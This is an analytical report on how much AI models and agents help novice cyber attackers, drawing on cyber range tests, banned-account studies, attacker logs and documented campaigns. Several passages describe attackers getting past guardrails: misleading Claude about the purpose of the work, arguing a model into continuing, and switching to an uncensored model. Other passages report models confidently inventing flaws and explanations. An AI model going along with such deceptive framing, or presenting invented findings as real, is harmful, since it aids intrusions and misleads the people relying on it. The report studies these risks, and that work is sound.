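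Most of these tasks test a narrow skill, while AISI's cyber ranges test a whole attack, starting once the attacker has access to the network. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, the 32-step corporate attack, in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in three. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be due to chance. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By the summer, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, the best of them in seven of ten attempts, according to CAISI (2026).

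AISI has since built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes one with stronger security controls and no planted route to a compromise. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved this range in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's results suggest that its true success rate on this range is above about 78 per cent.

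Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. A network error let the models reach protected internal services from the start, although they had no login details.

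AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so the result is close to U for an agent working alone. AISI did not report a G to compare it with. Removing the safeguards could have a far larger effect here than on RAND's challenges, but testing this would require a run with the safeguards on.

### Where agents still fail

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) tested whether 18 models could attack a realistic company network. Seventeen got into the network, and four, including Claude Mythos, reached administrator control in at least one version of the test. Only Mythos could carry out a full attack. It took administrator control in every attempt when it started with a stolen employee password, and it was the only model to succeed from outside without one.

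The finding was soon out of date. By 28 October, Booz Allen had tested 30 models and put three in its top category for autonomous attacks. Claude Opus 5 took full control of the network in every attempt, with and without a password.

The test also gave each model only a machine to attack from and no supporting software. Booz Allen found that Claude Sonnet rivalled Mythos when it had an attack harness, which connects a model to tools and memory and helps it recover from failures. Without one, Sonnet 5 had got no further than initial access. A novice may not be able to build a harness but could use someone else's, much as script kiddies use prepared code. Booz Allen sells cyber defence, and The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* points out that one of the company's figures supports what it sells and has not been independently verified.

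Booz Allen's results also show that refusals can depend heavily on the set-up, so a model that refuses one version of a task may still do much of the attack under another. When asked to avoid detection during an attack, OpenAI's general model refused, while a version tuned for cybersecurity work did the same task. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model in the ranking, scored 53 for progress through the whole attack, compared with 45 for GPT-5.5-Cyber.

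Agents did less well in *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which tested six systems on 110 security flaws in 15 real web applications and on eight simulated company networks with 156 machines. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in the company's Codex agent, did best. Across three runs, it exploited an average of 16.1 per cent of the web flaws and completed an average of 31.7 per cent of the tasks inside the networks.

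Running the agent again helps, but the benefit is limited. GPT-5.5 exploited 28.2 per cent of the web flaws in at least one of its three runs, compared with the about 41 per cent expected if every flaw had been equally hard and the runs independent. The agent probably couldn't exploit some flaws however often it ran, so a novice can't make up for all its weaknesses by rerunning it.

The failures often came from poor exploration or judgement. GPT-5.5 found 35 per cent of the flaws two interactions away from an application's start page but only 11 per cent of those six away. Agents also wasted effort on machines with no exploitable weakness. In one network, they took over a company wiki but did not search it properly for the passwords that led to the next system. More time might have helped. Liu and colleagues stopped every task after two hours, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy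 took more than seven times as long.

Liu and colleagues also tested the agents with more information. Telling GPT-5.5 where the web flaws were and what type they were raised its success rate from 16.1 to 33.0 per cent. Concrete hints about the networks raised the success rate on network attacks from 31.7 to 46.3 per cent. An expert might work out some of this information by examining the target, but a novice usually could not. The increases therefore roughly indicate how much a knowledgeable user could still contribute, though a real expert's hints would sometimes be wrong.

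Another agent, Claude Opus 4.7, stopped 12 of its runs on the company networks for safety reasons, and the researchers left those runs out of its 15 per cent average. This basic version of the test had 24 runs, three on each of eight networks. If all 12 refusals came from it, counting them as failures would roughly halve the success rate, to between 7 and 8 per cent. Removing the guardrails might therefore double the success rate for someone who could use only Opus 4.7. Someone who could switch to GPT-5.5 after a refusal would have little reason to want them removed, because GPT-5.5 did twice as well as Opus 4.7 even with the refused runs left out.

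Human defenders might stop some attacks that succeed in these tests. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy has automatic protection on its machines, but nobody investigates the alerts. Some of Liu and colleagues' networks included antivirus software or a simulated defender that reacted to suspicious activity. Agents could alter malicious files after antivirus software had removed them, but they kept setting off decoys and leaving warnings in the logs.

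Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautions that Zero Energy provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He still considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks without human help, Help Net Security reports. Both can be true because many companies are easier targets than one with a capable security team watching its network.

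### From an agent's success rate to a novice's

AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker. An agent's success rate can substitute for that measurement if the agent needs only an instruction that anyone could write, because whoever can start the agent should then succeed about as often as it does alone.

Let A be the agent's success rate when researchers run it, and s the chance that a novice gets it running properly against a suitable target. The novice's success rate is then about sA, and the uplift is

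Uplift ≈ sA − N

Novices rarely complete hard attacks unaided, so N is close to zero. If s is also close to 1, the uplift is close to A. This approximation would be much less reliable for a chatbot, because its user can make mistakes at every step.

Test conditions can make s look higher than it would be in practice, because researchers supply things a novice would have to find or work out.

| Test | What the researchers supplied | Guardrails | Defence |
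|---|---|---|---|
| RAND challenges | A practice target known to have a solution | Those of a public product | None active |
| The Last Ones | Access to the network and a planted route through it | System-level safeguards off for US models in CAISI's comparison | None active |
| Zero Energy | A machine connected to the network and an exact technical goal | Cyber safeguards off | Automatic protection, no security staff |
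| Cyber Weapon Index (Booz Allen's test) | A machine to attack from and, in one version, a password | Varied between models and accounts | Security software and intrusion detection |
| AgentCyberRange | An entry address, attack tools and short instructions for using them | Opus 4.7 refused some runs | Antivirus or a simulated defender in some networks |

The goal given to an agent can already include expert knowledge. On Zero Energy, AISI told the models to recover a scrambled form of the password for a particular administrator account. A novice might not know that this account exists or why it matters. They would more likely ask for the company's research files and leave the agent to work out the rest. A capable agent may well manage that, but a test that specifies the technical goal doesn't measure whether it can.

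An agent's success at the technical stages can also be much higher than the success rate of the whole crime. In the worked example of the five-stage attack, the novice had a 0.5 chance of choosing a suitable target, 0.5 of staying undetected and 0.4 of getting paid. Suppose an agent now handles the exploit and the movement through the network, and succeeds at each with probability 0.9. A laboratory test of those two stages would report a success rate of 81 per cent. For the whole attack, the novice's chance is

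0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 8.1%

That is 27 times the original 0.3 per cent, so 10,000 novices would succeed 810 times instead of 30. If the agent is so noisy that the chance of staying undetected falls to 0.1, they would succeed only 162 times, although the laboratory result would still be 81 per cent.

An agent's success rate can also understate what a person could achieve with it. AISI says that better supporting software, larger budgets or human steering could all improve on the Zero Energy results, which it describes as "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). Even a novice can restart a failed run or pay for a longer one. The effect of a novice's steering is harder to judge, because overruling a good agent could make it do worse.

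The effect of removing guardrails also depends on whether novices can get the unguarded version running. Someone who can install Claude Code may not be able to set up a refusal-stripped model on a rented machine, and can't get Astra with its safeguards off at all. (The best open-weight model that AISI had tested by June 2026 trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months.)

Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent completes 10 per cent of attacks with guardrails and 90 per cent without them. If 80 per cent of novices can get either version running, removing the guardrails raises the novices' success rate from 8 to 72 per cent, a gain of 64 percentage points. If only 30 per cent can get the unguarded version running, and the rest don't fall back on the guarded one, the novices' rate rises to 27 per cent, a gain of 19 points. The agent's own success rate rises by 80 points in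 both cases.

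## What attackers have been seen doing with AI

Tests with agents suggest that a novice could now complete some attacks that used to need an expert. Evidence about whether novices actually do so comes from accounts that AI developers have banned, files that attackers accidentally left exposed, and investigations of break-ins. Most of the attackers in these records used models with at least some guardrails, so the records show what people achieved despite them. They contain much less evidence of what guardrails prevented, because an attack abandoned after a refusal has no victim to report it.

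### Anthropic's banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic, the researchers' employer, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators had found the accounts. The researchers left out other accounts banned in that period because they lacked enough detail to match the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' methods. Four-fifths of the account holders had used Claude Code, so most had access to an agent and not just a chatbot.

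Most of them wanted help with preparation, the phase that Google's experts had rated the most costly. About 560, or 67 per cent, used Claude to develop malware, though some of them could have rented malware instead. Sixty-five per cent used Claude to disguise files or code, and only 54 people, or 6.5 per cent, used it for lateral movement between machines.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the person, including their intent and technical skill, up to 35 for how far the model could enable the harm, and up to 30 for the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. The researchers take this as a sign that AI is making sophisticated operations easier. They also saw more people of low and moderate skill using Claude inside networks those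 people had already entered, but they give no numbers for that group.

They accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. There were about 0.50 higher-risk accounts for every low-risk one in the first period, and about 1.28 in the second. For better detection to explain the whole rise, Anthropic would have to have become about two and a half times better at finding and documenting higher-risk accounts, compared with low-risk ones. That would be a large improvement in six months, so some of the rise probably reflects a change in what attackers did.

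The finding most relevant to novices is a weak correlation (0.28) between a person's skill and the rest of their risk score. Differences in skill account for only about 8 per cent of the differences in the rest of the score. Guru and colleagues conclude that technical skill no longer separates low-risk attackers from high-risk ones.

Claude graded each person's skill from their prompts and the tools they used. Random errors in these grades would make the correlation between skill and risk look weaker than it is. If half the variation in the grades were random error, the true correlation would be 0.28/√0.5, or about 0.40. But Claude may also have overrated novices by treating impressive tools it wrote for them as signs of their own skill, which would make the correlation look stronger than it is.

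Even a perfectly measured correlation wouldn't show who gained more from Claude, because the study has no comparison group. Without Claude, a professional with a score of 60 might have done the same things, while a novice with the same score might have done nothing.

The account with the highest possible score, 100, belonged to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. It tried to get into about 30 organisations in 2025 and had Claude do 80 to 90 per cent of the work, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' summary, *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*. The group misled Claude about the purpose of the work, and the guardrails of the time did not stop it from breaking into government and infrastructure targets in several countries. It used 30 of the catalogued methods, fewer than several low-risk accounts did. GTG-1002 stood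 out because it built software around Claude Code that let the agent move from one stage to the next by itself. People still set the direction and ordered the final copying of data.

All 832 cases involved models that Anthropic offered to the public, and Guru and colleagues don't report how often Claude refused. Anthropic has since begun blocking some requests to its most capable models in real time, including requests to develop ransomware or steal data in bulk. A similar study of the following year might therefore find less malware written with Claude, or the same amount written with other tools.

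### What attackers typed

Cisco Talos, the network equipment company's threat research group, published a more detailed record in August 2026. Programs such as Claude Code keep a log of the user's prompts, and Talos collected logs and related files that attackers had carelessly exposed. Some show exactly what a person asked for and whether they understood the answer.

Talos found that guardrails gave little protection because most attackers got past them without sophisticated methods. It also found that what people could achieve with AI depended largely on their existing skill, which is close to the opposite of what Anthropic's researchers concluded.

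After some discussion, a model wrote working software for flooding websites with traffic for an operator with little understanding of programming. The model later began to object, apparently because of the number of devices connecting to the system, and the operator had to argue for further changes. By then, the operator seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. Talos thinks the operator could make money from attacks if they can get the model to keep cooperating, but does not report any attacks.

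The refusals came too late to keep the basic tool from this operator, but they made the tool harder to maintain. A programmer can fix a fault without the model. Someone who can't read the code needs the model's help every time something breaks, so late refusals probably hinder novices more than experts.

A French-speaking operator got further, using AI to turn public research on a known flaw in web software into a system that looked for vulnerable servers, broke into them and collected passwords and access keys. Talos rates this person as a novice-to-intermediate programmer but an intermediate at running intrusions. The code was poor, with mislabelled flaws, duplicated sections and features that didn't work as described. The target list held 9,180 internet hosts, and the collected files came from 54 of them.

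That is a success rate of 0.6 per cent, which would count as near-total failure in a laboratory trial with one practice machine per person, but it still means 54 victims for an attacker who doesn't care whom they hit. Trials such as RAND's measure the chance of success against a given target, and an attacker whose program scans thousands of targets can succeed even when that chance is very low. Unskilled people may therefore do more damage than their results on a single machine suggest, provided they settle for the easiest victims.

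In one case in the logs, an attacker also replaced a guarded model with an unguarded one. A Spanish-speaking operator had built an agent to attack small cryptocurrency applications that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The operator spent a lot of time trying to get past the first model's objections, then moved to a model that Talos calls uncensored, which did the work quickly. In at least one application, the agent copied a database with more than 1,300 users and several hundred wallet records, and prepared a withdrawal.

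This is the closest the field evidence comes to showing the effect of removing guardrails, and the effect was large for this task. But it is a single case, and the two models may have differed in ability as well as willingness. The operator was probably not a beginner, since they had designed a persistent agent with its own memory and methods and built a working copy of a victim's application. Because another model was available, the first model's refusals mainly delayed this operator.

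One of the more skilled groups built Hephaestus, a platform with more than a dozen specialised agents. It could run an operation without human help, from reconnaissance to gaining lasting access to the victim's network. Its operators used it to compromise organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia. Talos found almost no sign that the models refused requests.

Two people with much the same goal used an AI model to hunt for software flaws. One, apparently a legitimate researcher, gave the model a list of permitted targets, a strict procedure and rules for keeping evidence, and ended up with more than 40 documented findings. The other asked for critical flaws of every kind at once, told the model to be creative and grew frustrated with the results. This second person also got more requests for proof of permission from the model. Talos expects reports produced with the second approach to be of little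 value. The comparison suggests that experts contribute partly by knowing what to ask for, though it involves only two people and probably different targets.

Other operators in the logs had uneven skills, and their results were uneven too.

| Operator | Skill, as Talos judged it | What worked | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender of bulk email | Intermediate to advanced with email, novice to intermediate at programming | A platform that could handle tens of millions of addresses | Messages failed an authentication check throughout, and the statistics were often wrong |
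| Cryptocurrency miner | Intermediate operator, novice to intermediate programmer | Up to 582 miners running at once, on machines reached through weak or default passwords | An attempt to keep the miners running worked on relatively few machines |
| Portuguese-speaking security tester | Junior to intermediate tester, less experienced programmer | Test tools that the model wrote and ran itself | About 1.9 million password guesses, none of them correct |
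| Chinese-speaking viewer of private camera feeds | Not stated | Access to recordings without an account | An attempt to take over the server |

The email sender became suspicious when a report listed all 2,050 messages as delivered, which anyone familiar with bulk email would find implausible. They pushed the model to find the fault, which was often in its own earlier work. A beginner would probably have believed the report. The sender had the judgement to question the result but lacked programming skill, which is easier for a model to supply.

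The mining case shows how easily an attack can be mistaken for one that AI made possible. The operator used AI constantly to run their servers, but nothing in the recovered conversations linked AI to the creation or use of the mining tools.

### The FortiGate campaign

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud computing business AWS, describes the largest well-documented campaign by someone of limited skill. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or small group got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. AWS rates the attacker's own ability as low to medium. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write tools, plan attacks and choose next steps inside a victim's network.

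The attacker got in through management pages that the firewalls' owners had left open to the internet with weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication, and did not exploit any flaw in the firewalls themselves. The attacker then reached the internal networks of several organisations, copied complete databases of login details and targeted the backup servers. Criminals often target backup servers before locking a company's files, but AWS does not report any ransomware or payment.

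The attacker failed at almost everything more difficult. They could not compile custom exploits, work out why an exploit had failed, or improvise when a network differed from the AI's plan. When they met good defences, they moved on to easier victims. This roughly fits the earlier worked example of an attack chain, for a novice who can skip the exploit stage. The victims' poor passwords let this attacker skip it, and AI helped with the tools and the planning.

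It is unclear whether an unguarded model would have taken this attacker further. AWS's published account doesn't mention refusals, though the logs may show some. But the attacker often noted that attempts had failed because a service had been patched, a necessary connection was closed, or a flaw did not apply to the version in use. An unguarded model could not have exploited flaws that were not there. It might have helped compile and repair exploits, if it was good enough at this and the attacker could tell it what had gone wrong.

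In this case, commercial services that presumably had guardrails were enough for a campaign across 55 countries. The easy break-ins therefore did not require removing those guardrails, and any effect of removing them would have to appear in the harder break-ins.

### ARTEX and the choice of model

In July 2026 a developer known as Autumn-27 published ARTEX, free software that connects a language model to hacking tools and divides an intrusion among several agents. Its stated purpose was authorised security testing. Attackers began using it within weeks. The developer withdrew it in October, but copies still circulate. Phillips (2026), in *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies*, reports that researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet in November.

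ARTEX has no model of its own, and its users can connect it to Claude, GPT, DeepSeek or several others. Their choice is therefore some evidence of how much guardrails matter to them. The FBI found that attackers' installations mostly use DeepSeek's Flash models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). The bureau attributes this to the models' ability, their low cost and the absence of visible guardrails on work presented as security testing.

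TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, has seen the same preference among experienced Chinese hackers. According to The Straits Times' *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*, its chief analyst, Charles Li, says that they want Western models but find that the guardrails take much more effort to bypass. If people who can get past guardrails still choose a less capable model to avoid the trouble, guardrails do hinder them. DeepSeek is also cheap, so it is hard to say how much. The same researchers had seen no attacks with the more powerful Kimi K3, which they attributed to its price.

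Prime Intellect's tests showed that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refuses most openly harmful requests, but the FBI's description suggests that it rarely refuses ARTEX users. If so, removing the model's refusals would make it look far more dangerous on a safety benchmark but would give these attackers almost no extra help.

An espionage group ran the largest ARTEX campaign made public so far. CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in October that a China-linked group it calls Vapor Panda had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. The group ran it mostly on DeepSeek, and a person stepped in at decision points with instructions in Chinese, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The agents used familiar techniques and switched to another route when one failed.

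Vapor Panda has been active since at least 2021, so it had little need for a model to teach it how to break into networks. It also had keys that a novice would not have. For an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent authentication keys from a 2022 copy of the mail server's directory, and later a network key that they said came from a 2024 leak. AI added speed. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) quotes a CrowdStrike executive as saying that a person at a keyboard typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500.

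The number of victims depends heavily on how one counts. CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at nine organisations, under 5 per cent of the targets. It also told a reporter that about 140, or roughly 70 per cent, had been compromised, but that figure includes cases in which it had only moderate confidence. Reported figures also vary for another ARTEX campaign, against customers of the backup service ConnectWise. The attackers tried to reach more than 2,250 customers' systems, and investigators have identified at least 162 as compromised, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026).

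The FBI says that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against many targets. That is plausible given how the software works, and it agrees with the tests of agents on practice networks, but the cases made public so far don't really establish it. CrowdStrike thinks a 26-year-old in China who used ARTEX and Claude Code probably stole about 67,000 people's data from South Korean financial institutions. Phillips doesn't say how skilled this person was, and a 26-year-old working alone may be an excellent hacker. South Korean police have also arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, mostly carried out with ARTEX, and iAfrica doesn't say how skilled they were either.

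Specialists disagree about Vapor Panda. Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group called the campaign a warning shot from unsophisticated "skids" (script kiddies), according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Investigators used to judge attackers partly by the commands they typed. When an AI agent chooses the commands, they reveal more about the model and the software around it than about the attacker.

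AI agents can also take over partway through an attack. In a smaller campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America, the security company Kaspersky found that people had broken in by hand and explored the network for about a day. Two weeks later they installed a link to an AI agent, and within three or four days they had administrator control. The attackers managed the first stage without help, so the case is little evidence of what someone without that skill could do.

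### The sceptical reading

Even if all these cases are accurate, there are reasons to doubt that AI has changed much. The FortiGate victims had weak passwords on pages open to the internet, and criminals were scanning for such mistakes long before language models existed. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reviewed 750 incidents and blamed basic failings such as weak authentication and misconfigured systems more than AI, according to an article reposted on longform.social. Nambiar also points out that there is no evidence yet of hacking with no human involved.

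These objections are fair, but they don't rule out a large effect. Weak passwords made the break-ins possible, but AI may be the reason one person of modest ability managed hundreds of them in five weeks. AWS believes this scale would previously have required a larger and more skilled team, though that is the company's judgement. To measure the effect, someone would have to find attackers of similar ability who went after similar firewalls without AI, and count how many they broke into.

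Comparisons over time are slightly better evidence. TeamT5 says that state-linked Chinese groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine work to AI. The groups might also have hired people or received more government orders, and nobody has data on similar groups that didn't use AI to compare them with. According to The Vanguard USA, CrowdStrike saw about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October before the month was over. Some of that growth could come from investigators learning to recognise ARTEX.

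### Who gets into the record

AWS and Talos could study their attackers because those attackers had left plans, passwords and logs publicly accessible. Careful attackers don't do this, and they are probably more skilled on average. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 novices and 200 skilled attackers use AI, and that 5 per cent of the novices but only 1 per cent of the skilled attackers expose their files. Researchers would find 50 novices and two skilled attackers. Novices would make up 96 per cent of the attackers found, compared with 83 per cent of those using AI, and researchers would have only two cases from which to learn about skilled attackers.

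AI developers' records are incomplete in a different way, because they don't cover what people do after moving to a model on their own machine. If the Spanish-speaking operator had started with Claude, Anthropic would have a record of the refused request for help with an attack, but not of the part that succeeded. Developers' records can therefore make guardrails look more effective than they are, and they contain almost nothing about attacks with unguarded models.

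Some attackers also appear to use AI accounts stolen from companies, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*. Banning a stolen account affects the company it belongs to, while the attacker may move to another stolen account, so a developer can count the same person several times.

Nearly all the publishers have something to sell. CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against attacks, so frightening reports can help them win customers. That doesn't make their accounts false, and the publishers' interests differ. AWS emphasizes how often its attacker failed, and recommends ordinary measures such as better passwords. Anthropic has a commercial reason to say little about crimes committed with its product, which makes it more believable that the crimes happened, but it also has a reason to show that it catches the criminals. Its published data are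 anonymous, so outsiders can't check the skill grades or risk scores against what the account holders did.

A developer could learn more by studying how users respond to a change in its own guardrails. When Anthropic began to block ransomware requests as they arrived, some of the people it was already monitoring must have had requests blocked. The company could count how many gave up, how many rephrased the request until it worked and how many left the service, and compare novices with skilled users. It still wouldn't know what those who left did next, unless their files were later found on an exposed server.

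## When AI narrows the skill gap and when it widens it

Records of attacks can't show whether AI helps novices more than skilled attackers, because nobody knows what either group would have done without it. Experiments and competitions that include both groups provide better evidence, and their results conflict less when grouped by task. A model narrows the gap when it can do the job and the person only has to ask for it and use the answer. On open-ended work, people who can steer the model tend to benefit more. When an agent carries out the work itself, the operator's skill matters much less for routine success, though someone still has to choose the target and rescue failed runs.

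### Short tasks that the model can do

The best evidence that AI can narrow the skill gap comes from reverse engineering, working out what a compiled program does without its source code. Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) recruited 24 self-described experts and 24 novices for *Decompiling the Synergy*, a paper presented at the NDSS security conference. Each person analysed two small programs with deliberate weaknesses, one with a language model and one without, in random order. They could read the code but not run it. They explained in writing how to reach a secret the program protected, and two researchers graded each explanation out of 8.

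Participants worked for 109 hours in total. The researchers measured the rate of understanding by dividing each score by the minutes taken. Novices averaged 0.04 points a minute without a model and 0.07 with one, a gain of about 98 per cent based on the unrounded figures. Experts did not improve significantly with a model, and the assisted novices' rate did not differ significantly from the experts'.

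These novices had about two years' experience of reverse engineering, compared with six for the experts, so the result is weak evidence about people who have never tried it. The evidence is also stronger for the doubling than for novices matching experts, because a trial this small can easily miss a real difference between two groups. Testing each group's improvement separately doesn't establish that novices gained more than experts.

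Elsewhere, the paper gives the novices' unassisted rate as 0.06, which would make their gain far smaller. That figure is probably an average over assisted and unassisted sessions, because the scores quoted beside it, 4.79 for experts and 3.12 for novices, match the averages for all sessions. If so, experts still understood considerably more of each program than novices did, even though novices had a model's help half the time. Understanding the program matters more than speed to an attacker with no deadline.

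Novices who used a model also varied widely in speed. Five of the ten fastest people with a model were novices, but so were nine of the ten slowest. The two groups consulted the model about equally often overall, but the fastest people asked fewer questions about each part of the program, and most of them asked when they first saw it.

Even experts understood four standard algorithms more than twice as fast with a model, but they spent at least three times as long on two pieces of custom code. Three participants reported a security flaw that the model had invented. The study ran in 2024 and 2025 with models such as GPT-4o, and newer models might do better on the custom code. Still, the pattern suggests why AI narrows the skill gap on some tasks and not others. A novice can rely on the model's knowledge of a published algorithm, but unfamiliar code requires someone to notice when the model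 is wrong.

### The NeuroGrid competition

Hack The Box, a company that sells security training, ran a much larger comparison in November 2025. Its NeuroGrid competition set 36 challenges over 72 hours. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares the 120 AI-assisted teams and 958 human-only teams that attempted at least one challenge. Each ratio below is the AI-assisted teams' solve rate divided by the human-only teams' solve rate.

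| Teams, by rank | Ratio | Challenges, by difficulty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 | Very easy | 2.40 |
| Top 25% | 2.84 | Easy | about 3.4 |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | Medium | 3.89 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 | Hard | 2.97 |

(The figure for easy challenges comes from dividing the two average solve rates.)

AI appears to have helped weaker teams most, but the teams chose which contest to enter. AI teams had to connect an agent to the competition, which casual entrants might not bother to do. In *Neurogrid CTF*, one entrant, 0ca (2025), describes coming fifth with an agent that could already attempt Hack The Box challenges before the event. More than half of the human-only teams solved nothing, compared with just over a quarter of the AI teams. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the solve rates were 27 per cent with AI and 16 per cent without, a ratio of about 1.7. That ratio is almost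 the same as for the top 5 per cent of teams, so much of the apparent benefit to weaker teams may be due to human-only teams that barely tried.

Rank is also a poor measure of skill here, because it depends partly on AI. Beginners with an excellent agent could finish in the top 5 per cent. The ratio would tend to shrink near the top anyway, since it cannot exceed 1.67 when the human group already solves 60 per cent of the challenges.

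The results by difficulty also depend on the measure. The AI teams' lead shrank from 23.5 percentage points on very easy challenges to 14.2 on easy ones, but the ratio of AI to human results rose. That ratio fell on hard challenges, which is consistent with a limit to what the models could do. The best human team solved three challenges that no AI team solved.

AI may have widened the gap in speed. AI teams in the top 5 per cent solved challenges about four times as fast as their human counterparts, while SecurityBrief UK reports that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5 per cent slower than comparable human teams and often got stuck in unproductive loops. Some of those slow solves may have been on challenges that a similar human team would have abandoned. Sources also disagree about the average, with Hack The Box reporting that AI teams were 43 per cent faster and Help Net Security describing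 them as marginally slower.

### Open-ended work

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* followed 41 participants in a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges and a chat assistant built on Claude models. Participants with more experience of using AI succeeded in 62 per cent of the tasks they worked on with the assistant, compared with 27 per cent for the less experienced.

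Among participants who knew little about hacking, 64 per cent of those experienced with AI earned medium or high scores. Of those who also lacked AI experience, 85 per cent completed at most one challenge. The researchers conclude that skill with AI can partly make up for missing security knowledge. But they measured AI experience by how many security challenges a person had solved with AI, so the experienced group had already solved such challenges.

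The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the conversations. Strong participants told the assistant what they suspected and gave it the relevant error messages or results. Weaker participants often pasted in the whole challenge and asked for a solution, and on harder challenges they kept following a mistaken idea. Some repeatedly asked for a complete answer, which worked 13 per cent of the time. Hardly anyone, skilled or not, rejected a command the assistant proposed.

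This supports the view that open-ended work rewards skill, but the study observed people instead of assigning them to different ways of working. The two bug hunters in Talos's logs, one methodical and one who asked for everything at once, also support it, as do the agent tests by Liu and colleagues, in which concrete hints about web flaws roughly doubled the success rate. Individual novices could still gain a lot. One participant with no experience used the assistant to learn the concepts behind each challenge, solved several and came second among people at that level.

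### Handing over the whole task

An agent can remove much of the need to ask good questions. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave the two programs from the NDSS experiment to nine models working alone. The prompt described the challenge but suggested no strategy. Each model made five attempts at each program, and another model, GPT-5.1, scored the explanations out of 7. Three people checked 200 of its judgements and found 94.5 per cent of them correct.

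| | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Ten best humans | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Ten weakest humans | 1.7 | 0.7 |

For each of the three models in the table, the researchers could rule out a score more than one point below that of the best humans. The models took about 11 minutes per program, while the best humans averaged 75 minutes on the first program and 47 on the second. The researchers had ranked people by how quickly they understood the programs, not by score alone.

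A person who gave these tasks to one of the three models would need almost no skill in reverse engineering. Someone in the weakest group would gain about five points, while someone in the best group would mainly save time. This would narrow the skill gap much more than the chat models did. But both programs had fewer than 500 lines. In a sample of 4,000 real programs, 1.9 to 39.1 per cent, depending on the type, were too large for a million-token context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

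Agents beat most people in the university contest as well. The best one, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 of the 17 challenges for about $95 and would have come second among the human teams. Participants could use the same model through the chat assistant, so the way they used it probably held many of them back. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a student competition in which autonomous agents, and people and agents working together, also did better than human-led chat on challenges that needed repeated testing and many tools.

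The agent's developers returned to the five challenges it had failed and helped it solve two of them, which would have put it in first place. On one of the two, the agent had used its whole budget trying to open a graphical program on a machine without a display. A person with reverse-engineering experience told it to read the code instead and supplied a file the agent couldn't download. Expert help therefore raised the total from 12 challenges to 14, a modest gain.

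Getting a stuck agent going again sometimes takes less knowledge. 0ca mostly watched for agents that had stopped and encouraged them to try something else. A novice will find it harder to deal with a model that fails but gives a convincing answer. In about 12 of the 17 runs in which Doria and colleagues' models scored zero, the model barely examined the program but still produced a full explanation with invented claims. An expert would probably notice. In a real attack, a novice might find out when the exploit failed, but wouldn't necessarily know why.

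Whether agents narrow the skill gap also depends on who adopts them. In a 2026 Hack The Box competition, 17 of the top 25 teams had agents, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. The company doesn't claim that the agents caused those rankings. But if skilled attackers adopt agents before novices do, the gap could widen for a while, even though the same agents would help novices more.

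### Why Talos and Anthropic disagree

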